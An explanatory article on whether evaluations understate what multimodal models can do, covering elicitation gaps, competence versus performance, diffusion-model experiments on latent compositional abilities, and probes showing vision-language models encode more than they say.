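# Hidden capabilities in multimodal models: do evaluations understate what models can do?

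## What it means for a test to miss a capability

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in or produces images, video or sound as well as text. Developers and researchers use evaluations to measure what such a model can do. An evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a fixed way of presenting them to the model, and a rule for scoring the results. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability being tested, or that it has the ability but the test did not bring it out. Elicitation refers to methods for bringing out an ability that a model already has.

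In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that answers questions about pictures, on a photograph shrunk to a seventeenth of its original pixels. They asked the colour of a purple bag in it, and the model got it wrong. They then cut the area around the bag out of the shrunken photograph, enlarged it to eight times its width and height, and added it as a second picture. The model then answered correctly. Enlarging a picture adds no information, so everything the model needed was already in the photograph it had failed on.

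Other failures resembled the one with the bag. Ge and colleagues collected the failures at that level of shrinking that a close-up from the full-resolution original would fix. Enlarging the pixels the model had already seen fixed 47% to 73% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions, while enlarging a random patch of the same size fixed 1% to 3%. In other cases, the shrunken image lacked the necessary information. For example, the model called a spider on a sail a bird until it received the full-resolution pixels.

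### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a bilingual person who speaks their first language unless the occasion demands the second. Someone who overheard only the person's everyday conversation would not hear the second language, but would be wrong to conclude that the person did not know it.

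The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to machines. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone uses psychologists' research on infants as an example. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when researchers show them objects that either rest on a surface or float in mid-air, they stare longer at the floating ones, so they have some knowledge of gravity that their poor motor control hides.

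An easier test does not always reveal a hidden ability, though. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to talk, perhaps because their vocal tracts cannot form the sounds, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it safer to say that the competence is absent. Likewise, an English speaker who has never learned Mandarin lacks the knowledge to follow a Mandarin sentence.

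Evaluators can't observe competence directly, so they need a measurable substitute. Here, *capability* means what people can get a model to do under some testing procedure within a stated budget, and *performance* means the model's score under one particular procedure. Park and colleagues similarly define capability independently of how anyone prompts the model. Under their definition, even a latent intervention, which directly changes the model's internal vectors while it runs, can show that a capability exists.

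### Three kinds of model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes pictures and text and answers in text. Software first resizes the picture to fit a limit on pixels. A visual encoder then divides it into a grid of small squares and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). A projector converts these into "visual tokens" that a language model can take as input, and the language model processes them together with the question and writes the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. On one of the benchmarks that Ge and colleagues used, a typical shrunken photograph took up 247 tokens, and only four of them covered the area holding the relevant object. The enlarged copy of that area got 256. An ability can be lost at any stage. The encoder may fail to register a detail, or the detail may reach the language model and have no effect on the answer.

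During training, developers add random noise to images, and a text-to-image diffusion model learns to predict that noise using a conditioning vector, which encodes the description of the image. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes what it predicts to be noise, step by step, until an image is left. A person, or a second network that recognises features such as shape and colour, then has to judge whether the picture fits the description. Because the description affects the picture only through the conditioning vector, a wrong picture may mean that the model cannot draw the thing described, or that the vector does not trigger a drawing ability the model has.

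In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether Google's video generator, Veo 3, could solve visual problems. They supplied a picture of each problem as the first frame, along with an instruction. For a maze, the instruction was that a red circle should slide along the path to a green one. Veo 3 returned an eight-second clip, and any solution had to appear in the motion. Google's service passes the instruction through a language model that rewrites it, so the video model may not have found every solution itself. Wiedemer and colleagues think the rewriter probably solved their Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, symmetry puzzles and robot navigation, they checked that a language model alone could not reliably find the answer from the picture.

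### What an evaluation protocol fixes

An evaluation protocol is everything the tester decides before running a test: the prompt, the image format, the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and how to treat refusals. Any of these choices can cause the test to miss an ability the model has.

The wording of the prompt alone can decide the result. When Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to complete symmetrical patterns, scores for the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points on recognisable shapes and 64 on random patterns. A tester who used only the worst prompt would have reported a much weaker model.

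Testers can easily overlook image formatting because much of it happens out of their sight. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) traced what commercial services do to a drone photograph of 8000 by 6000 pixels that contains a car 20 pixels wide. Anthropic's service shrinks the photograph, so the car is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude. OpenAI's default setting rejects the file, so the model never answers. Vohra and Xu then asked current models 601 questions about small details in large photographs, first with each photograph as it was and then with an overview plus up to nine tiles cut from the original. Without any change to the models, tiling raised the scores of Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points. It raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 50.7% to 83.7% by avoiding the rejections.

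Tools matter for a similar reason. Vohra and Xu also let the models name the region they needed, then sent a close-up of it. On Gemini, this matched or beat the tiles with about 40% of the image tokens. A test without such a tool measures only what a model can extract from the images it is first given.

The number of attempts matters most for generators, because their output varies from run to run. Veo 3's results improved substantially when it had ten attempts instead of one. The score also depends on which part of the output the tester marks. Veo 3 tends to keep animating after it has finished a task, so a tester who marks the last frame can fail a clip that showed the right answer a second earlier. Marking the best frame avoids this, but users can't rely on the resulting score because they don't know in advance which frame is best.

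Vohra and Xu let every model reply that the image did not show enough detail, and marked that reply wrong, along with every rejected photograph. This rule is defensible for measuring useful answers, but it gives an honest "cannot tell" the same zero as a mistake, while a guess has some chance of being right.

### The elicitation gap

The idea fits in two lines of notation. Let $S(m,p)$ be the score of model $m$ under protocol $p$. Let $B$ be a budget, which says how much effort, computing time and access to the model the tester may use, and let $P_B$ be the set of protocols that the budget allows. The capability of the model within that budget is its best score over those protocols:

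$$C_B(m) = \max_{p \in P_B} S(m,p)$$

If $p_0$ is the standard protocol, the elicitation gap is

$$G_B(m) = C_B(m) - S(m,p_0)$$

For GPT-6.1 Sol on the 601 photograph questions, with a budget that allows tiling, the gap is at least 83.7 − 50.7 = 33 points. It could be larger, because a protocol that nobody tried might do better. Any report of the gap has to state the budget, because "elicitation" can loosely mean either rewording a few prompts or training the model for another month, and these can give very different gaps.

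If the standard protocol is within the budget, $S(m,p_0)$ is a lower bound on $C_B(m)$. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails under one protocol may still succeed under another. Trying more protocols can raise the best known score but never reduce it. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes this geometrically, as elicitation enlarging an inner region of demonstrated behaviour.

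*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have repeatedly drawn previously latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI, cites work by the evaluation group METR on certain agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. Differences in elicitation affected the results of those tasks much more than differences between model versions did. This evidence comes from language models and agents, so it gives a reason to expect that tests also miss capabilities in multimodal models, but it doesn't show how much they miss.

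The lower-bound argument can fail when a model earns its score through a shortcut, such as answering an "image" question from the wording alone. The model did answer correctly, but its score doesn't establish any minimum level of visual ability.

The other is luck. Measured scores contain noise, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to lie above the true value. This is a known hazard of reporting only the best prompt. Repeated attempts raise the same problem. A model that guesses blindly among four options has about a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. By contrast, Vohra and Xu asked models to read five-character codes drawn from a set of 22 characters, where a blind guess succeeds about once in five million tries, so one correct reading is strong evidence of ability. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign of ability and a rate near one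 as a sign of reliability. That rule is reasonable for a maze with many wrong routes but would be a poor one for multiple choice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success, under a fixed computing budget, exceeds a set minimum.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model, training it further on a small set of examples, and the model's score on a task jumps from 10% to 70%. The training may have revealed an ability the model already had, which the original test missed, or it may have taught the model something new, in which case the test missed nothing. Which of these happened is the central dispute about hidden capabilities, and the starting score cannot settle it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out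 that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical in a model's behaviour. The difference matters for safety because people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more of both.

One test is to ask how much information about the task the method supplies. Donoway and colleagues measure it in bits. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer given the model's current predictions; a surprising answer costs many bits and an expected one few. They add these costs up and subtract what the fully trained model would need for the same number of fresh examples:

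$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on new examples. The remainder, the "excess description length", is the useful information that training moved from the examples into the model. If the answers are random, its expected value is zero, however long the training runs. The same paper explains how one example can be enough for elicitation. If a model already has several ways of responding to "What is 2 + 2?", a single sample answer can show which one the tester wants.

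In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure the length of the shortest program they can find that adapts a model to a task, including any examples, prompts or changes to the model it needs. For Olmo3-32B, an open language model, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised accuracy on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. None of the unadapted models they tested had scored above 29.6%. The program is far too short to contain a course in arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been in the model already. Similarly, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

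The evidence is less clear for SmolLM3, a smaller model that reached its best mathematics score only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. That size does not prove that the programs taught the model something new, because these lengths are upper bounds and a shorter program may exist. Finding a short program is still good evidence that the model already had the capability.

It also matters what the information is about, because the answer to a four-option question is only two bits, and a tiny hint on each question could supply it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) separates a multimodal model's "natural" capability, with no help, from its "intrinsic" capability, with the prerequisite steps correctly supplied. The purple bag is an example of the second, because Ge and colleagues took the bag's position from the benchmark's own annotations and so told the model where to look. When they asked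 models to find the relevant area themselves in photographs shrunk that far, the models' boxes covered the centre of the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. The enlarged picture therefore showed that the model could recognise the bag's colour, but not that it could have found the bag.

The second test is to apply the same method to a model known to lack the ability. If the score rises there too, the method is supplying the answer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran their adaptation methods on a version of Olmo3-7B with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Its best score in mathematics was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the ordinarily trained version. On an instruction-following test, however, the random version reached 26.6% and the trained one 68.5%, so a good part of the trained version's score is weak evidence of what it had learned beforehand.

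A random network is an easy control to pass because it lacks language and every other ability, as well as the one being tested. A stricter control would be a model that differs from the original only in lacking that ability. Researchers generally have to train such a model themselves, on data whose contents they know completely, to be sure they have one.

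## Controlled training runs: image generators that can before they do

Park and colleagues trained small diffusion models on simple computer-generated pictures and saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. They then tested whether the checkpoints could draw a type of picture that was not in the training data. Early checkpoints could not draw it by any method the team tried. Later checkpoints could, but often not in response to an ordinary prompt. Park and colleagues hypothesized from these results that generative models acquire capabilities suddenly and consistently during training, and that ordinary prompts may not bring them out.

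### Concept space and concept signal

A concept, in this work, is a property of a picture that can vary, such as colour or size. A concept space is a coordinate system with one axis for each concept. If colour runs from red to blue along one axis and size from large to small along the other, large red circles sit at one corner and small blue circles at the opposite one. Formally, a vector $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ lists the concept values, each varying independently of the others, and a process $\mathcal{G}$ turns that vector into an image. The *concept signal* of concept $i$ is

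$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{G}(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

which measures how much the image changes when that concept changes slightly. Park and colleagues adjusted the colour signal through their choice of colours. A nearly pure red and a nearly pure blue give a strong signal, while a reddish grey and a bluish grey give a weak one. Ignoring a strong concept adds more to a diffusion model's error in predicting noise than ignoring a weak one. As expected, the models learned a concept in fewer training steps when its signal was stronger.

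In the main experiment, each image was 32 by 32 pixels and showed one circle at a random position. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles. The test was to draw small blue circles, which combine a size and a colour the models had seen only separately. The prompt was a set of numbers giving the colour and size. The team used a separate classifier to label the colour and size of each output, then plotted a model's average output as a point in concept space and followed it through training.

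The point first headed for one of the training classes. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization. A prompt for small blue circles produced something close to small red ones when size had the stronger signal, and something close to large blue ones when colour did. The path then turned sharply towards the correct small blue corner. The usual curves of training loss and accuracy did not clearly show when this happened.

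### Three ways to ask for a small blue circle

Park and colleagues suspected that a model could already combine the two concepts at the turn, even though its pictures were still wrong. To check, they took five runs with different random starting points and tested checkpoints from each in three ways.

The plain prompt gave the colour and size as they appeared in training, for example (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) for the amounts of red, green and blue. *Overprompting* exaggerated the colour, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The team tried five settings, including the plain prompt, and reported the best score.

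The latent intervention left the prompt alone and changed the conditioning vector, $h$. The team found the part of $h$ that pointed in the "blue" direction and added more of it, then subtracted a vector for "large":

$$h' = h + \alpha\, h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, h_{\text{large}}$$

They tried four values of $\alpha$ and four of $\beta$, so 16 combinations. Neither method involved any further training.

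With plain prompts, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never succeeded. With overprompting or the latent intervention, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps, when the path turned. All five models had learned to combine size and colour at about the same time, but an evaluator using plain prompts would have concluded that only some of them could.

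### Failure before the turn

Overprompting and the latent intervention also failed before the turn, which is the most informative part of the result. Both methods push the model towards blue, and the intervention also pushes it away from large. If that push were enough to produce a small blue circle, it should have worked at 3,000 steps as well as at 6,000. Picking the best of several settings doesn't explain the later success either, because Park and colleagues tried just as many settings on the early checkpoints without success.

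An early checkpoint is a closer match than a random network because it has the same design, data and starting point, but it is still an imperfect control. It has had less training in everything, so it may lack other skills that the intervention depends on. The two methods began to work at about the same time, but they are closely related, because the "blue" direction in the latent intervention comes from feeding an exaggerated blue into the model. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

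Park and colleagues tried two further methods. One was classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in which the model predicts the noise both with and without the description, and the software then amplifies the difference. It helped only after the turn, and the turn remained sharp however strongly they applied the guidance.

The other method was to transplant the embedding module from the final checkpoint into earlier ones. This small module turns the prompt's numbers into the conditioning vector, which a larger image network uses to draw the picture. In some runs, the patched models began drawing small blue circles at about the same time as overprompting (exaggerating the prompt) started to work. This suggests that the image network could already draw them and that the remaining training mostly improved how the model processed its prompts. In other runs, the transplant did not make the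 model succeed any earlier, so this explanation does not cover every case. The transplant also adds something learned later in training, which makes it a less clean test of the earlier checkpoint than overprompting. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Transplanting learned attention patterns, which control how a model uses earlier words, into an earlier checkpoint can bring out an ability there.

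### Incomplete captions and photographs of faces

Captions on real images leave out details. Few people write "red strawberry", so a generator may learn that redness is part of being a strawberry and draw a red one when a user asks for yellow. Park and colleagues imitated this by training models on images of red triangles, red circles and blue circles. They removed the word "red" from some of the triangle prompts and then asked the models for a blue triangle. As they removed the word from more prompts, the models learned more slowly and the triangles shifted from blue through purple to red.

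When the word was missing from half of the red-triangle prompts, overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while three of the five runs still failed with plain prompts after 2,000. Incomplete captions had therefore made the models look less capable than they were.

The team also trained models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as hats and smiles. In one experiment, they left out women wearing hats. Plain prompts for such pictures failed throughout the 2 million training steps, and the outputs ended up close to women without hats. Under latent intervention, however, accuracy began to rise at about 500,000 steps. In another experiment, the model had to draw smiling women after training on the other three combinations of gender and smiling. The path turned as before, but the model had not fully learned the combination after 2 million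 steps.

### A theory of the turn

In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) replaced the image generator with a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. A network has to copy its input vector to its output. The training examples form clusters, each lying along its own axis and standing for one concept, and the test point combines all of them. A cluster's distance from the origin, $\mu_k$, represents the strength of the concept signal, and its variance, $v_k$, represents the variety of the data. For a one-layer linear network that starts with very small weights, the output for concept $k$ at the test point after training time $t$ is approximately

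$$\mu_k\left(1 - e^{-a_k t}\right), \qquad a_k = v_k + \frac{\mu_k^2}{s}$$

where $s$ is the number of clusters. The network learns concepts with a strong signal or varied examples first, and progress slows towards the end. This matches the order of learning in the image generators. But in this network each concept develops separately, so the path never doubles back.

A second layer makes the concepts interact. The weight $w_k$ that carries concept $k$ from input to output now grows roughly as $\dot{w}_k = 2a_k w_k(1 - w_k)$. It stays tiny at first, then rises quickly and levels off at 1. Unwanted connections between concepts also grow, and by luck they can push the output towards the right answer. Once the strongest concept's own weight becomes large, it suppresses those connections, and the output moves back towards a training cluster. The output turns towards the right answer again only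 when the next concept's weight starts to rise quickly. Error on the unseen combination therefore falls, rises and falls again. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained diffusion models on coloured circles. For an evaluator, this means that early progress on a new combination can be accidental and disappear with further training.

The equations may also explain why overprompting can work before plain prompts do. In a linear network, a larger input gives a proportionally larger output, so an exaggerated "blue" can make up for a weight that has not finished growing. Moderate exaggeration has little effect while the weight is still close to zero. This pattern resembles overprompting's failure before 6,000 steps and its success soon afterwards.

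The theory does less to explain why some abilities stay hidden. In the theory, learning can fail when unwanted connections suppress a concept's weight before it can grow. But the weight would then stay near zero and exaggeration should fail too, whereas exaggeration worked in Park and colleagues' unsuccessful runs.

### Objections to the experiment

These models are very small, and their training data depict a very simple world. A standard run took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and the training set covered only three combinations of two concepts. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational, such as "riding", which relates a rider to a horse.

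Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) ran a somewhat harder test in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, using pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another. They froze each trained model and used example pictures of the target to find a vector that steered the model towards it when added to the encoded prompt. In one experiment, where no training picture had a square in front, plain prompts for a red triangle behind a green square failed, but adding the vector produced the right picture more than half the time. When they left out just one combination of shapes and colours, plain prompts worked well and scored highest of all. The gap between plain prompts and the added vector on a new combination therefore depends on what else the training data contained.

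Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, likewise found that the number of distinct combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of images. But models trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels drew larger ones reliably only up to 24 pixels and failed from 27 onwards. Neither more data nor classifier-free guidance removed this limit. A model's success at drawing small blue circles, which recombine values it has already seen, therefore gives little reason to expect success at a circle with a 27-pixel radius, which requires a value outside the training range. The study set the sizes through ordinary inputs, so a latent intervention might still do better.

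Another objection is to the assumption that concepts are independent and lie along straight lines. They are not independent in the training set, where every small circle is red. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) examined the straight-line assumption in FLUX.1, a large image generator. They prompted it for ordered series, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and recorded its internal vectors. The vectors for the intermediate stages did not lie on the straight line between the two ends. When the team steered the model along that line, the pictures tended to stay at the starting state and then jump to the final one, although plain prompts produced the stages in between. A simple latent intervention can therefore miss abilities that a prompt reveals, so its failure is weak evidence that an ability is absent.

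Park and colleagues' scores also depend on classifiers. One was perfect on held-out synthetic images, while the other was right about 95% of the time on gender and 97% on smiling. Both had to choose a value for each concept, so even a garbled image would receive a colour and a size. Other teams reduced this risk. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues counted incomplete pictures as failures and checked their classifiers against human labels for 5,400 generated images, finding 96.6% agreement. Sethi and colleagues measured circles directly from the pixels. Classifier error could shift Park and colleagues' percentages, but it is unlikely to explain why the circle models went from failure to near-perfect scores at the same point in all five runs.

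Finally, ordinary users of a commercial image generator cannot edit its internal vectors. This limit matters for estimating what users will do with a model, but it matters less for estimating what the developer, or anyone who has downloaded the weights, could do. Overprompting needs access only to the input. In these experiments, however, the input was a list of numbers that the tester could exaggerate precisely, which is harder to do with words.

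It may be possible to access a hidden capability without changing the vectors. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, trained a diffusion model to draw pairs of handwritten digits and held back eight pairs. The usual sampling method gives the network both digits at once. When the team instead queried the same network separately for the left and right digits and added the two results, errors on the unseen pairs fell from 323 to 171. The weights were unchanged and the method supplied no example pictures, but each drawing step took three network calls instead of two.

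### Evidence from large image generators

Repeating the full experiment on a commercial-scale generator is difficult because it requires checkpoints from throughout training and a training set whose gaps are known. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) points out that the training data of many large generators, such as SDXL, are not public, so nobody can be sure that a combination is new to them. The paper instead tested a model trained on a known set of 50 million Flickr images, and searched the captions for unusual combinations. The model drew at least some plausible pictures of combinations that the search had not found. This is preliminary evidence that larger models can combine concepts in new ways, but it does not show that they have abilities that prompts fail to bring out.

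Experiments that change how a large generator receives its prompt address that question more directly. Park and colleagues showed a few examples in which overprompting improved pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used open generator. In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) studied the same generator more systematically. It often mixes up attributes when a prompt names two objects, such as "a red book and a yellow vase". The researchers froze the image network and searched for a better encoding of each prompt, using correct pictures as a guide. On a benchmark of such prompts, this raised the average colour score from 0.36 to 0.75 and the texture score from 0.43 to 0.73. The image network could therefore draw many of the scenes it had been getting wrong, much as earlier checkpoints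 in the controlled runs succeeded when given a later embedding module.

The team optimised a separate encoding for every prompt, so the correct pictures could have taught the model something. A single linear adjustment to the text encodings, trained on a small collection of pictures and applied to all prompts, also improved the scores, which is more persuasive evidence.

Similar steering gave mixed results on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used 200 example pictures for each target. The steered model drew laboratory beakers more accurately, but often failed to make a person walk left, and sometimes turned the person to the right. A likely reason is that "walking left" appeared in only 431 captions, while "walking" appeared in more than 3.45 million. Steering also became much less effective in their small models when captions left out the relevant concepts.

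The broadest evidence comes from *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026). Developers often improve finished image generators with reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring pictures. This training makes the generators better at drawing requested words and combining objects. Meral and colleagues took six models improved this way, each based on SD3.5-M or FLUX.1-dev. They then froze the original models and added fixed vectors to their internal activations, which recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement.

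The gains extended to prompts that the original model rarely got right. The team selected prompts for combinations of objects on which SD3.5-M had failed in all three attempts. In a fourth attempt, it succeeded on 14.9% of them. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 64 points, and the fixed vectors recovered 97.7% of that gain. Much of the vectors' effect on drawn text depended on how the image part of the network processed the prompt. When the team restored the original text signals there, only 20.5% of the vectors' gain remained. This fits the idea that the generator could already draw more than its prompts brought out.

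A high recovery rate alone does not prove that the ability was there before. Meral and colleagues ran the same test on models that had been taught to draw six fictional people, whom the original generator could not have learned to draw. Fixed vectors still recovered 68% to 83% of that improvement, though this was less than for reinforcement learning. A fixed vector can store information about one person's face. But the vectors for drawing text were the same for every prompt and so could not contain the particular words requested, which means the frozen generator had to supply the letters.

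## Reading the internals: what vision-language models encode but do not say

Park and colleagues changed an image generator's internal vectors and looked at what it drew. Researchers can also read a model's vectors without changing them. If a vision-language model names the wrong breed of dog but the right breed can be read from its internal vectors, its answer understates what it extracted from the photograph. The model may still have been unable to give the right answer, and this possibility is the main difficulty in interpreting the evidence.

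### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as its input. To find out whether a visual encoder separates breeds of dog, for example, a researcher runs labelled photographs through it and averages the vectors for each photograph into a single vector, $h$. A linear probe then gives each breed a probability:

$$p(\text{breed} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

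Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, $W$ and $b$, while the encoder stays fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on new photographs. When the probe predicts a number, such as an angle, the usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so a high score means that the encoder has already put the information into a simple form. A larger probe might itself compute the breed from raw details, as a new vision model would.

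Researchers compare a probe's score with chance and with the model's own written answers about the same images. Some also train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports this control for LLaVA-NeXT, an open VLM. The shuffled-label probes for dog breeds scored 4.7% to 6.1%, about what guessing would give. This control can catch mistakes such as test photographs that also appear in the training set. It is weak evidence that the probe has not learned the task itself, because no classifier can predict random labels on new photographs. A better check is to give the same kind of probe a poorer input, such as the vectors from before the encoder's first layer. If it still scores well, the probe is learning the task itself rather than reading out what the model has encoded.

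Researchers can also avoid the problem by not training anything. If a task involves matching two parts of a picture, they can compare the model's vectors for those parts directly, usually by cosine similarity, and take the closest pair as the answer.

### Encoders that outscore the models built on them

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, mostly used this second approach. They took four ready-made VLMs, each joining the same language model, Vicuna, to a different visual encoder whose original weights were unchanged. This let them compare each VLM with its own encoder on six tasks that need no outside knowledge.

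In three of the tasks, one picture has a dot marked REF and another has four dots marked A to D. The model has to pick the dot that matches REF. Depending on the task, the match is the same body part on a different animal, a part with the same function on a different object, or the same point in a scene under different light. In the other tasks, the model has to identify which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings shares the style of a third, or which of several pictures shows a different object from the rest. To test the encoder on the dot tasks, the team compared its vector at REF with its vectors at the four options and chose the most similar. Only the distance task needed a trained read-out.

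With an encoder called DINOv2, the scores were:

| Task | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with a blank picture | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Same part of an animal or object | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Part with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Closer object | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Matching art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
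| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 32.5% |

The encoder alone beat the VLM in all 24 combinations of encoder and task, though the size of the gap varied. In one case, even the encoder did no better than guessing, with SigLIP scoring 24.8% at matching parts by function. Three widely used VLMs, InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, also generally scored lower than their encoders alone.

Fu and colleagues repeated their read-outs at each later layer and found that they generally still worked, which is evidence against the explanation that the projector or the language model destroys the visual information. The clearest exceptions came in the language model's last layer, where DINOv2's scores on art style and function fell sharply. The team suspects that this layer loses visual detail in producing the next word.

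Another possibility is that the prompts were bad. To test this, the team placed up to ten trainable vectors in front of each prompt and adjusted them on 1,000 examples, leaving the model itself unchanged. These vectors need not correspond to words, so they can affect the model in ways that rewording cannot. Scores rose slightly with one vector, and further vectors added little. However, the team told the models to reply directly with a letter, so this result doesn't rule out larger gains from prompts that ask for reasoning first.

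The remaining explanation is that the language model doesn't use what it receives. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, with 5,000 examples of each task and 16.7 million adjustable parameters each time. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped most. After this fine-tuning, the language model attended more to the dots and their labels on the dot tasks.

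The fine-tuned language model also became less biased towards particular answer letters. Before fine-tuning, the VLMs spread their choices over the letters in much the same way whether they were given a picture or a blank. The team measured the distance between how often the VLMs chose each letter and how often it was correct, where 0 means identical. On matching parts of animals and objects, fine-tuning the language model reduced this distance from 0.337 to 0.078, whereas the distance was about 0.39 after fine-tuning either of the other components.

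Changing how the language model used the encoder's vectors helped more than changing the vectors, with the same 5,000 examples and the same number of adjustable parameters. This comparison is more informative than the higher scores, because 5,000 examples may teach an ability as well as reveal an existing one.

However, the comparison favours the encoder because, as with the purple bag, someone had already done part of the task. The read-out program had the positions of the five dots and a rule for comparing them, while the VLM had to read the labels, find the dots and work out what to compare. The VLMs also received the pictures stitched into one image. When the team gave the odd-object task to models that accept several pictures, Qwen-VL reached 43.0%, which was above chance but well short of the best encoder, and two others stayed close to guessing.

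### Details that lack a word

Chandhok and colleagues looked for where a VLM loses the answer. They trained linear probes on the encoder's vectors, the projector's output and the language model's output vectors, then compared the probes' predictions with the model's written answers. Their datasets included Pascal VOC, which contains photographs of everyday objects, and Stanford Dogs, which contains photographs of dogs labelled by breed.

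| Model and images | Encoder | After projector | Language model's output vectors | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, Pascal VOC | 98.0% | 99.0% | 57.6% | 38.0% |
| InstructBLIP, Pascal VOC | 98.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Pascal VOC | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| InstructBLIP, Stanford Dogs | 93.6% | 92.6% | 28.5% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Stanford Dogs | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |

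InstructBLIP is a version of BLIP-2 trained further to follow instructions. Its much higher scores in the last two columns suggest that BLIP-2 often failed because it did not respond properly to the question, even though its encoder had separated the objects. InstructBLIP's score still fell 25 points from its output vectors to its text. A tester who read only the text would have underestimated both models' ability to recognise objects.

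Dog breeds are different, because most of the loss comes before the model writes anything. Chandhok and colleagues suspect a shortage of training examples, since only 0.17% of the data used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 concerned dog breeds. The language model may have learned the breeds' names from text without learning which visual vectors go with them. A larger language model helped, but even the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT named only 49.4% of the breeds, compared with 86.9% for a probe after its projector. The gap was smaller for counting. LLaVA-1.5 was right 81% of the time about scenes with one to four objects, while a probe on its encoder reached 93%.

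This study did not test the effect of changing the training data, so its explanation remains a hypothesis. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea more directly in *VLMs Need Words*. In photographs for a dot-matching task like Fu and colleagues', they sorted the reference points into those with a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, and those without one, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame.

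When Qwen3-VL-8B could reason in writing before it answered, it matched 65.3% of the named points and 47.9% of the unnamed ones. Comparing its internal vectors directly matched 68.6% and 61.6%, so the written answers fell short by 3.3 percentage points on named points and 13.7 on unnamed ones. These gaps may be slightly overstated, because the team reported the layer that gave the best result.

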